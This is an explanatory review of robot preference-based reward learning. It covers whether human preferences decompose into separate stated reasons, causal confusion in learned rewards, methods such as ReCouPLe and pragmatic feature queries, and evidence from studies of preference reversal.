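# Do human preferences about robot behaviour split into separate reasons, and do stated reasons match choices?

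## Learning what people want from comparisons and reasons

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot how people want it to behave. A person watches pairs of short recordings and picks the better one in each pair, a program fits a scoring function to those picks, and the robot is trained to get high scores. The method suits behaviour that people recognise when they see it but cannot easily program or demonstrate, such as how a many-jointed arm should move near someone sitting at a table. More recently, researchers have also collected a reason for each pick, either by asking the person or by having a language model suggest one. In both cases, the researchers assume that the reason given is what caused the choice.

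*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the form of the method that later robot work builds on. A trajectory is a recorded stretch of behaviour, stored as a sequence of states and actions and shown to people as a video clip one or two seconds long. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. The answer gives the person's overall preference, with everything taken into account. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and the simulated robots trained on about 700 answers per task. The program uses these answers to build a reward model, a learned function that gives preferred trajectories higher scores. The reward model works from features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory such as the robot's speed or distance from a person, or from raw data that contain them.

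### What one choice leaves open

Suppose a person compares two trajectories for a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it. In trajectory A, the arm moves at 20 centimetres a second and stays 40 centimetres from the laptop. In trajectory B, it moves at 50 centimetres a second and passes within 15 centimetres. The person picks A. Because A is both slower and farther from the laptop, we can't tell from this choice whether the person cared about speed, distance or both.

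The usual training procedure does nothing to settle this. It connects scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability of preferring one option:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is trajectory A's total score over its time steps. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the probability of choosing A is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 for A gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points estimates the chance that one player beats another. Training adjusts the reward model to make its probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

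For the cup, one reward model could give a point for moving slowly, a second could give a point for keeping away from the laptop, and a third could give half a point for each.

| What the reward model counts | Chance of choosing A (slow, far) over B (fast, near) | Chance of choosing C (slow, near) over D (fast, far) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Distance only | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Both, at half weight | 0.73 | 0.50 |

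All three fit the person's choice equally well. They differ only on C and D, a pair the person has not been shown. All three would still fit equally well after a thousand more comparisons in which the slower motion is also the more distant one.

Choosing pairs carefully, for example by showing the person C and D, would help, but real motions differ in far more than two ways. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes almost the same scene, except that the person corrects the robot by hand instead of comparing clips. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so a learner can fit the correction and still infer the wrong reason for it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of an arm carrying a coffee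 mug, uses the term "unintended learning" for what happens when a robot treats every side effect of a push as deliberate.

Ngui and colleagues tested a way to help a learner identify which object matters to a person. They first put an irrelevant cup beside the laptop and corrected the arm's motion, but none of their models identified the laptop as the object that mattered. When they instead moved the laptop and kept the robot's motion fixed, so that the motion could not explain the change, one model recovered roughly the intended preference. They produced all the corrections themselves, so the result concerns what a learner can extract from such data and does not show whether ordinary users would give similar corrections.

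*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate how much a person values each option, how much attention they paid, and which answer they lean towards by default. It concludes that neither a larger network nor more passively collected choices can recover the person's considered ranking without further assumptions. In the cup case, a weak preference for distance could mean that the person cares little about the laptop, or that they barely looked at it.

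### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on a feature that accompanied the preferred trajectories but did not cause the preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to pick up the larger of two boxes, where the larger box is red in every comparison. A reward model that has learned to prefer red boxes makes no mistakes until the larger box is blue. In the paper's simulated version with cubes, a standard model trained on comparisons got 98 percent of picking comparisons right, but 54 percent after the researchers swapped the colours.

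*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) turned this from an anecdote into a research problem. The study used three main tasks, all in simulation. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label the comparisons, so the data included no human judgements. They took a well-trained policy (the rule that selects the robot's actions), replaced varying shares of its actions with random ones, and compared every possible pair of the resulting trajectories. The largest dataset held 52,326 comparisons from 324 trajectories.

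The reward model also received distractor features, which have no bearing on the true reward. These included the joints' angles and turning speeds in Reacher, and the spoon's orientation and the position of the patient's head in Feeding. The researchers tested the reward model on comparisons it had not seen, then trained a new policy to maximise its scores.

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Task success, trained on the learned reward | Task success, trained on the true reward |
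|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, fast-turning joints had coincided with slightly higher reward, and the spinning arm turned its joints far faster than in any of the recordings. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it, and the scratching robot swung the end of its arm in circles. The learned reward scored these behaviours above the successful ones, so the problem was not simply that the training algorithm had failed to find a good policy. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the spinning arm 45.0 and the competent arm 3.4, although the competent arm scored higher on the true reward.

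Removing the distractors sharply improved the behaviour in Reacher but did not help in Feeding. The misleading feature in Feeding was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which was part of the true reward. Nearly all the recorded spoons approached from the front, so the model learned "further in this direction is better" instead of "closer is better". A person who gave "the spoon was closer to the mouth" as their reason would have pointed to a feature the model was already using, so stated reasons may not fix this kind of error.

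Tien and colleagues also found that random labelling errors made the trained behaviour worse even where accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. In one Feeding setup, success fell from 97 percent to 4 percent when they hid information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. In a preliminary test, fifty rounds of new comparisons drawn from the robot's latest behaviour did not fix the problem. But in a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward model.

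Because the labels came from a formula, the study shows that a learner can go wrong even when the choices contain no human inconsistency. The same can happen with human labels. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained a reward model on 300 comparisons that one of them had labelled without seeing the true scores. The model predicted unseen choices with 97 percent accuracy. Yet when a simulated arm searched hard for the actions that scored best, it failed to open a drawer in all 20 attempts, while a policy that imitated demonstrations opened it every time. They attribute the failure to close pairs rather than to distractors. The labeller could not tell 55 of the pairs apart, and the search depended on knowing the order within those pairs. Reasons attached to the clear choices would probably not have supplied that order.

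Before this work, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had asked people which feature of a car's driving was most responsible for their choice, because a comparison alone carries so little information. Tien and colleagues added a causal motive for asking, which is that a choice does not identify its cause. They proposed that where people know which features matter and which are incidental, a learner should use that knowledge. Much of the present interest in reasons starts with their study. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, cite it when they explain why they collect written explanations alongside choices, and so do Hwang and colleagues.

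### Separable, causal and reportable

That request merges three questions.

One question is whether the preference is separable, meaning that how a person ranks options on some features does not depend on the fixed values of the others. In the cup example, the preference is separable if the person prefers slower motion at every distance from the laptop, and greater distance at every speed.

Another question is whether the parts of a preference cause the choice. A feature is a causal reason if changing it, with the rest held fixed, would change the choice or its probability. To find out whether speed was a causal reason for picking A, one would change the speeds, keep the paths the same, and ask again.

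The last question is whether people can report the causes of their preferences. A stated reason is what a person says made them prefer one trajectory over another, and it may not match a causal reason.

In the cup example, a person's preference can be separable even if only one feature caused their choice. Suppose someone always takes the motion that stays farther from the laptop and uses speed only to break ties. Their preference is separable because slower is better at any given distance and farther is better at any given speed. But speed did not cause them to choose A over B, since A stayed farther from the laptop and they would have chosen it at any speed. They might report this accurately, and a robot that recorded "slower" as a reason for the choice would be wrong, even though they do like slow motions.

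Ngui and colleagues include in their experiments a preference that the robot should avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup, but not when carrying a closed one. When the cup is open, distance can be a causal reason, because swapping the two distances and keeping the speeds the same would make the person switch to B. But the preference is not separable, because how the person ranks distances depends on whether the cup has a lid. The person may still explain it easily, by saying "it could have spilled on the laptop."

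Finally, the person who decides by distance might answer "because it was slower", perhaps because the difference in speed was easier to put into words. The preference is separable and the choice had a clear cause, but the stated reason is false. Asking the person to explain again might only produce the same answer, but showing the pair again at equal speeds would reveal the mistake.

Methods for learning what people want differ in what they assume about preferences and reasons. A robot that asks people to compare two trajectories separately on named axes, such as speed and care, needs their preferences to divide along those axes. A robot that learns from stated reasons needs the reasons to be causes of the choice and the person to report them correctly. If a language model proposes the reasons, the person does not have to put them into words, but a proposed reason must still be one that influenced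 the choice. Researchers also cannot infer causes from a large set of choices without further assumptions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives assumptions sufficient for interpreting statistical patterns in such data causally, questions whether typical data collection meets them, and warns that differences in what individual users want can distort the patterns.

Two views of human preference differ on how often these conditions hold. On the first, people have preferences about features that shape their overall judgement, so more detailed questions recover information that a comparison alone loses. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) build on this view in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, though they grant that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. On the second, people judge a motion as a whole or form their preference while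 choosing, and the reasons they list afterwards may not be what produced the choice.

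## The view that preferences are built from separate reasons

People who prefer one robot motion to another can usually give some reason. Someone who picks the slow path that keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop might say "it stayed clear of the laptop", and might say the same about a robot carrying soup or watering a plant. If preferences are built from separate reasons, this remark describes a lasting part of what the person wants. It combines with other parts, such as a liking for slow or smooth motion, to form their overall preference. A robot that learned the parts could predict choices it had never asked about, perhaps even in new tasks.

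Reasons also carry more information than choices. A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit, the amount in a single yes-or-no answer. Picking one feature from a list of seven can add as much as 2.8 bits. In the cup example, the remark about the laptop, if true, shows that the person doesn't care only about speed.

Basu and colleagues gave this argument a precise form in their driving study. They assumed that people tend to name the feature that made the most difference, which depends on how much the feature matters to them and how far the two trajectories differ on it:

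P(naming a feature) ∝ exp(β × weight of the feature × difference on the feature)

Here β is larger for people who answer more reliably. If two trajectories differ equally in speed and in distance from other cars, and a person names distance, the program infers that distance probably has the larger weight.

Ten students with driving experience then taught a simulated car their own preferences. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that also asked which of seven features was most responsible for the choice. The program learned one reward model from each set, and the students compared the resulting driving in ten new scenes. They chose the car trained with the feature questions 74 percent of the time, and rated the usefulness of those questions 5.8 out of 7 on average. This is some of the better evidence for the view, because the researchers did not tell the students what to prefer.

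In a pilot, people's choices were also more consistent with their estimated preferences when a feature question came with each comparison. The reliability coefficient for choices rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which means the chance of choosing a trajectory with a half-point lead rose from 69 to 94 percent. Thinking about reasons may have helped, and most users thought it did. But the program also chose different pairs when a feature question would follow. Those pairs differed in only a few respects, so they may have been easier to judge.

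Simulations in the same study suggest that asking for reasons is fairly safe even when people guess. As the simulated feature answers became more random, the learned reward got worse, but no worse than the reward learned from comparisons alone. This result does not cover people who consistently name the wrong feature, because their errors add up over many answers instead of tending to cancel out as random errors do.

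The researchers chose the features in the driving study. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators could name their own axes for comparing two trajectories.

### One score per feature

Peng and colleagues wrote the view down as an equation. In their main example, a person teaches a program which mushrooms to pick, and each mushroom has a texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The value of a mushroom is a weighted sum:

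R(mushroom) = w₁R₁(texture) + w₂R₂(colour) + … + w₆R₆(smell)

Each R scores the possible values of one feature, such as a pleasant or stinky smell, and each w sets how much that feature counts. A preference of this form is additive, so a pleasant smell adds the same amount whatever the mushroom's colour. A wish to avoid the laptop only when the cup is open does not fit, because the value of distance from the laptop depends on the cup's lid.

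If preferences are additive, a program can ask about the parts directly. As well as asking whether a person prefers mushroom A or B, it asks whether they prefer A's size or B's size, A's colour or B's colour, and so on. Peng and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each pair of feature scores, just as the usual method applies it to total scores. Training then reduces a mixture of two errors:

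loss = (1 − β) × error on overall choices + β × error on feature choices

This β is a mixing weight, unrelated to the β in the driving study, and a value of 0.5 worked best. The extra questions reveal details that can't be seen from an overall choice, for example that someone chose mushroom A even though they preferred the smell of B.

This equation does not fit a person who simply prefers a football to a basketball, the exception that Peng and colleagues grant. Adding a feature called "is a football" would make the equation fit, but it would only restate the choice and would not help predict what the person thinks of a tennis ball. If a program asks this person which ball has the better colour, they may well answer, and training would then treat colour as part of their preference. Peng and colleagues leave a full analysis of such cases to future work.

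One safeguard is to let people skip the feature question, as Basu and colleagues did. In a simulation, this option increased the probability that the program gave to rewards close to the true one, from about 0.6 to 0.8. Skipping helps people who know they have no reason to give, but not people who make one up without noticing.

### Reading silence as irrelevance

Peng and colleagues also ask people to describe which features mattered to a choice, and infer that any feature a person leaves out did not matter. This inference comes from pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than they literally say. If a cooperative teacher says "I chose it for its colour and shape", a listener normally assumes that weight played no part.

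The program uses this inference to make new training data. Suppose each mushroom has two features, and the first is its poison content. A person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and says the first feature mattered. The program swaps the values of the second feature and adds a comparison the person never made, in which ⟨0, 2⟩ beats ⟨10, 1⟩. The number of new comparisons grows quickly with the number of features. If a person names one feature out of six, swapping every combination of the other five gives up to 31 new comparisons from one answer.

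In the coffee cup example, suppose the person picks the slow, distant path and mentions only distance. Swapping the speeds produces a new comparison in which a fast, distant path is preferred to a slow, near one. The speed-only and distance-only reward models disagree about this pair, so the program can rule out the speed-only model without asking the person to compare the new paths.

The new label can be right even if speed matters. If distance gives the chosen path a lead of 3 points and speed adds 1, that path still leads by 3 − 1 = 2 after the swap. But if distance was worth 1 point and speed 2, and the person mentioned distance because it was easier to describe, the chosen path falls behind by 1 and the label is wrong. For an additive preference, the swapped labels are all correct as long as the features a person mentions outweigh the ones they leave out.

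However, a reward model can learn the wrong preferences even from correct labels. The winning path was better on speed in the original pair and worse by the same amount in the swapped pair, so an additive reward model fits both pairs best by giving speed no weight. It would then give the same score to two paths that are equally far from the laptop, though the person would choose the slower one.

Peng and colleagues recognised that an unmentioned feature might be irrelevant in general, or only in this comparison and for these values. They chose the second, more cautious reading, so the program swaps only the values that appear in the pair. This limits how many false comparisons it can create. But a reward model still generalises from its comparisons, so it ends up treating a feature as irrelevant everywhere if that feature was judged irrelevant in many separate pairs.

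Research on human decisions gives a reason to doubt the inference itself. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list everything that mattered to them in a major decision, then to tick the relevant items on a longer list. In the first study, 62 business students considered the choice of a business school. On average they ticked 6.0 objectives that matched something they had written and 7.6 that they had not thought of, and 71 percent had missed at least one of their own top five. In another study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives but still left out about half. They rated the omitted objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had come up with themselves.

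A long list may prompt people to tick objectives they would never have acted on. Still, the internship students gave only 2.9 to an irrelevant objective the researchers had slipped in, so they were not rating everything highly. A more serious difference is that these students were recalling objectives from memory, while a person comparing two clips can see how they differ, so forgetting may be less common with robots. On the other hand, people asked why they chose a clip may mention only the one or two most obvious factors.

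Later methods differ in how they treat what a person leaves unmentioned. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations instead of comparisons, with a robot arm that carries a mug near a laptop and a person. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. The researchers then add small random changes to the other numbers and penalise the reward model if its score changes. They don't delete those numbers, because a single mistake by the language model would then remove information the robot needs. Strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty, so something the person didn't mention can still affect the score. The researchers also note that people often say just "Stay away", without specifying from what. In those cases, a language model compares the demonstration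 with the shortest path and proposes what the person meant.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) offers another interpretation, that people attend to only some features in each comparison. A feature they overlook doesn't affect that choice but may still matter to them. Peng and colleagues would have concluded that the feature was irrelevant, whereas the 2026 paper proposes naming it before asking. Twelve people tried this with a coffee-carrying robot, though the researchers had told them beforehand which four objectives the robot should meet.

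### The mushroom study

Peng and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people who made no mistakes. They wrote six reward functions for mushrooms, of which two used all six features, two used three, and two used only one. The program learned fastest from overall choices, feature answers and descriptions together. The advantage of combining them was largest when only one feature counted, which makes sense, because the features people don't mention are then most often irrelevant. Peng and colleagues think real preferences usually depend on a few features, and how much their method helps in practice depends on whether they are right.

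They then recruited 36 people online and split them into three groups of 12. The first group made only overall choices. The second also answered questions about each feature, and the third did both and described which features were important. Everyone answered 30 questions, five for each reward function. As in the simulation, the third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models, especially when few features mattered.

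The researchers gave participants the reward functions, trained them to work out each mushroom's score, and asked them to choose accordingly, so the preferences in this study were not the participants' own. The results show that people can apply a scoring rule and report which parts of it they used, but not that people who like one mushroom more than another have such a rule in their heads.

Peng and colleagues do not report how often participants' feature answers agreed with their overall choices. One could check this by combining each person's answers about colour, smell and so on, using the assigned weights, and seeing whether the total predicts which mushroom they picked. Peng and colleagues do report the accuracy of the reward models trained on the answers, but that can be high even if individual people contradict themselves fairly often. High agreement between answers and choices would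 also be hard to interpret here, because it might only show that participants did the arithmetic correctly. The same check would be more informative for people judging robot motions that they actually care about.

The study also measured effort. The group with feature questions found it harder to describe their preferences, took longer and reported more frustration than the group that made only overall choices. The group that also wrote descriptions reported none of these problems, even though it had the most to do. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters is more natural than judging every feature. They may be right, but each group had only 12 people, so the differences could be due to chance.

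A second experiment used descriptions of flights that people had written for an earlier study. One person wrote "american or delta prefered. more stops good, but long length of stops bad". GPT-4, a language model, listed which of eight features were relevant in each description. The method again learned faster than one that used overall choices alone. Few travellers want more stops, but this person was describing a reward function that researchers had generated at random. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether a program can use untidy language, but not of whether that language reflects how people choose flights.

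### How ReCouPLe uses a reason

Unlike the method of Peng and colleagues, ReCouPLe does not need a list of features that a program can measure and swap. Hwang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Masked IRL*, developed it for the experiments with red and blue cubes. ReCouPLe turns a sentence such as "it avoids collisions" into a direction in embedding space, then trains the reward model to explain the choice by how far each trajectory's embedding lies along that direction.

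The first step is to turn everything into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model called T5 converts the reason into a vector ψ and a short description of the task into a vector θ. A separate network converts each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ) of the same length, and training changes only this network. The trajectory's reward is the dot product φ(τ) · θ, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

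Next, the program splits the trajectory's vector in two. One part lies along the reason, and the other is whatever remains, at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Taking the dot product of each part with θ gives two scores, which add up to the total reward. Hwang and colleagues treat the first score as the reward explained by the person's reason, and the second as the reward from everything else relevant to the task.

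Training then combines three terms. The first, the reason loss, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the reason score alone, so the preferred trajectory has to score higher on the stated reason. The second, a consistency term, stops the remainder from explaining the choice. The third keeps the reason score below a set share of the total, because otherwise training could put the whole reward into that score.

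The two variants of ReCouPLe differ in the consistency term. The equality variant penalises the squared difference between the two trajectories' remainders. The inequality variant only requires the preferred trajectory to lead by more on the reason than on the remainder. It also applies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to the total score.

An example with two-number vectors shows why the choice of variant matters. The first number is distance from the laptop and the second is the speed of the coffee delivery, though the numbers in the real method have no such simple meanings. Trajectory A is (3, 1) and trajectory B is (1, 2). The person picks A "because it stayed farther from the laptop", so the reason direction is (1, 0). The task direction is (1, 1) because both distance and speed are desirable.

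| | A = (3, 1) | B = (1, 2) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason score | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Remainder | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total reward | 4 | 3 | 1 |

This person gave up some quickness for a larger gain in distance, and correctly reported that distance decided their choice. The equality variant still adds a penalty of (1 − 2)² = 1, because the remainders differ. Training can remove that penalty only by scoring the two trajectories as equally quick. The reward model then favours the quicker of two paths less strongly when both are equally far from the laptop. Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant can cause the same mistake. Comparisons in which people name quickness as their reason would counteract this effect, so it should be greatest for things that people care about but rarely mention.

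The inequality variant allows this trade-off. A's lead of 2 on the reason is well above its lead of −1 on the remainder, so this part of the loss is already small.

Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality variant when a few recurring reasons explain most choices and the trajectories differ little in other ways. They recommend the inequality variant when reasons are more varied. They say the equality variant "may overly penalize legitimate differences".

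The reason score is also proportional to ψ · θ, which depends only on how T5 represents the reason and the task description. If the two representations were at right angles, the reason score would be zero for every trajectory, however good the reason was. Some overlap is likely in the cube experiments, because the task descriptions mention "the larger cube" and the reason is "the cube is larger". People's own reasons may share fewer words with the task description.

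### Results with cubes and pucks

In the cube experiments, a simulated robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the other two. Each task had 1,000 comparisons. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still scored the right trajectory higher. Guessing would give 0.5. One baseline, RFP, adapts Peng and colleagues' approach by treating the reason as an extra feature to compare.

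| Reward model | Pick, trained on two tasks | Place, trained on two tasks | Pick, trained on four tasks | Pull, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, no reasons | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.540 | 0.867 |
| Several tasks, no reasons | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 0.907 |
| Several tasks, reason as extra feature (RFP) | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, equality variant | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 0.860 |
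| ReCouPLe, inequality variant | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.867 |

The first row repeats the same single-task models under both headings. With two tasks, the equality variant raised accuracy on picking from 0.540 to 0.820, but only 0.06 of that gain came from training on a second task. With four tasks, the benefit was less clear. The equality variant did worse on pulling than all three baselines, including the single-task model without reasons. Averaged over the four tasks, it scored 0.878 with the colours swapped, compared with 0.864 for the multi-task model without reasons. The extra tasks had already made colour an unreliable cue for that baseline, since the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the others.

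The advantage was much larger when the robot worked from camera images. After the colour swap, the single-task model scored only 0.167 on picking, so it was mostly choosing the red cube. The equality variant scored 0.707 with two tasks and 0.960 with four. With four tasks, the multi-task model without reasons scored 0.533.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the consistency term, average accuracy on the swapped cubes fell from 0.872 to 0.726 with two tasks and from 0.878 to 0.745 with four, where it was lower than that of the multi-task model without reasons. Most of the benefit therefore depends on this term's rule that the remainder should not explain the choice. The rule was correct in these experiments because the trajectories differed in which cube the robot handled and in little else that mattered. It is the part of the method most likely to fail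 when people trade one thing off against another.

The other experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves a puck. Hwang and colleagues trained the reward models on three tasks (pushing the puck, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall), then tested them on a new one, lifting the puck with no wall. This is the most direct test of the claim that reasons carry over between tasks, because a model that had learned what lifting and avoiding the wall each contribute could recombine them. The equality variant scored 0.663 on the new task and the inequality variant 0.627, compared with 0.547 without reasons and 0.553 for RFP. Both variants did worse than the baselines on one training task, pushing around a wall, where the equality variant scored 0.843 and the inequality variant 0.823, compared with 0.893 without reasons and 0.900 for RFP.

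The reasons in Meta-World were varied, so the inequality variant should have had the advantage, but average accuracy over the four tasks was nearly the same, at 0.750 for the inequality variant and 0.755 for the equality variant. The expected difference appeared in an experiment where background colour was a misleading cue. After the researchers reversed that cue, the inequality variant scored 0.793 and 0.900 on the two pushing tasks, compared with 0.713 and 0.760 for the equality variant and 0.367 and 0.227 for the multi-task model without reasons.

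A robot might not need a reason for every choice, or a fixed way of expressing it, which would make collecting reasons more practical. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, the equality variant still scored 0.783 on the swapped picking task. Replacing the single reason with 16 different phrasings, such as "object is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised its score from 0.820 to 0.867.

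### Reasons written by a program

No person made the choices or gave the reasons in the ReCouPLe experiments. In the cube experiments, a program paired a trajectory that handled the larger cube with one that handled the smaller cube, marked the first as preferred, and attached the same true reason every time. The experiments show that a reward model can make good use of a correct hint about what matters, but not whether people would give such a hint.

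In Meta-World, the program built in more of the view that the experiments might seem to support. The benchmark defines each task's reward as a weighted sum of components, such as gripping the puck and moving it towards the goal. The program added up these components to decide which trajectory won. It then calculated how much each component had contributed to the winner's lead, and sampled a reason with a probability that rose with the contribution:

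P(reason j) = exp(Δⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Δₖ)

Here Δⱼ is the winner's lead on component j. If the two leads were 2 and −1, as in the coffee example, the program would give the first component as the reason 95 percent of the time and the second, which counted against the winner, 5 percent of the time.

The simulated preferences were therefore additive by construction, and the reasons nearly always named something that had helped produce the choice. The inequality variant's loss also has the same form as this sampling rule. With two components, minimising it raises the probability that the program would have given the stated reason. This makes the test favourable to the method.

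Hwang and colleagues defend the sampling as realistic. Drawing on standard models of choice from economics and psychology, they argue that people usually cite the main factor but sometimes mention a lesser one. Their simulated people do the same, but they never give a reason because it sounds sensible or name a feature that had no influence on the choice. The tests varied the wording and number of reasons but never made them systematically false. Hwang and colleagues say that the method assumes people's reasons are reliable and that it still needs testing on real robots with natural human input.

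The researchers also wrote the shared reasons in these experiments. They listed "finishes at goal spot" as a possible reason for all the Meta-World tasks, and "lifts puck cleanly" for both lifting tasks. The transfer result shows what a learner can gain if the same reasons recur across tasks. Researchers would have to collect reasons from the same people across several tasks to find out whether they do.

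A more recent study did use human reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot driving to a goal around obstacles. For each choice, the annotator could select several tags, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict the tags as well as the choice. The researchers then trained the robot on an ordinary task reward combined with the model's scores, which were given a weight of either 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators judged the resulting behaviour without knowing which method had produced it.

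| What the reward model learned from | Preferred in blind comparisons, weight 0.1 | Preferred in blind comparisons, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons roughly doubled the rating at one setting and nearly tripled it at the other. But regularisation alone did at least as well. Regularisation here means penalising scores that are very large or that jump from one moment to the next, so it uses no information about why people preferred anything. With regularisation, adding reasons barely changed the ratings, although the robot kept farther from obstacles.

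The reasons may have helped here in the same way regularisation did, by making a reward model trained on little data less erratic. Training the model to predict a second set of labels can do this whether or not the labels describe what drove the choice. Nayak and colleagues did not train a model on the same tags shuffled between comparisons, which would have shown how much the tags' content mattered.

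## The view that preferences are holistic or formed while choosing

A robot that learns from reasons treats each reason as part of a preference the person already has. Two claims count against this. The first is that some preferences are for an option as a whole and cannot be split into separate reasons. The second is that many preferences do not exist until someone asks a question, and the form of the question helps to create them.

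A preference could be holistic without being formed while choosing, and vice versa. A person might have liked one style of robot movement for years, as a whole, without liking any part of it separately. Their answers to questions about the parts would be meaningless. Someone who had never thought about robots might instead form a preference on the spot by weighing speed against distance. They could answer questions about speed and distance sensibly, but might give different answers if the robot asked in another way.

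### Preferences for a whole

The simplest example is a person who just prefers footballs to basketballs. With robot motion, a pause in the middle of a reach may look considerate when someone's hand is in the way but like a fault when the table is empty. A slow approach may seem calm if the arm also withdraws slowly, but hesitant if it then darts back. The person likes how the parts fit together, so "Do you prefer A's pause or B's pause?" has no good answer.

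The claim that preferences are holistic has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, preferences are not additive, but a more complicated formula could still describe them. An example is the wish to keep only open cups away from the laptop. In the strong version, no formula built from features that people can name could describe the preferences. The strong version is hard to establish, because a longer list of features might succeed where a shorter one failed.

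People who work on preference learning often take something like the strong version for granted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2026) calls individual preferences "often inexpressible" and gives this as a reason for learning from comparisons. But a preference can have parts that the person can't express. For example, someone may dislike a motion because the robot's wrist jerks slightly, but be unable to say what bothered them.

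### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

There is much more evidence that people form preferences while answering, and it begins with gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet (high probability) | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
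| $ bet (large prize) | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If people have a single underlying value for each bet, the bet they choose should also get the higher price.

In the first experiment, 173 students judged six pairs of bets with imaginary money. They chose the P bet about half the time, but then usually put a higher price on the $ bet. This pattern is called a preference reversal, and 73 percent of the students showed it for every pair in which they had chosen the P bet.

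| | Higher price for the P bet | Higher price for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Careless answers do not explain these figures. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each person has a true favourite and sometimes misreports it. Even at its best fit, the model predicted that reversals in both directions would be equally common, but one kind made up 42.5 percent of the answers and the other 3.1 percent. The students weren't indifferent either. When they chose a P bet and later reversed, they had rated the strength of their preference at an average of 3.10 out of 4, compared with 3.06 when they did not reverse.

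Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by proposing that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs and buying prices instead of selling prices, produced fewer reversals but supported this explanation. People were more likely to price the $ bet higher when its prize exceeded the P bet's by more (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses affected choices but not prices.

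In a third experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They made each decision three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last one. Eleven still reversed at least once. The experimenter then tried to get these eleven to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after learning how their answers could cost them money, and two refused, insisting that both answers were how they really felt.

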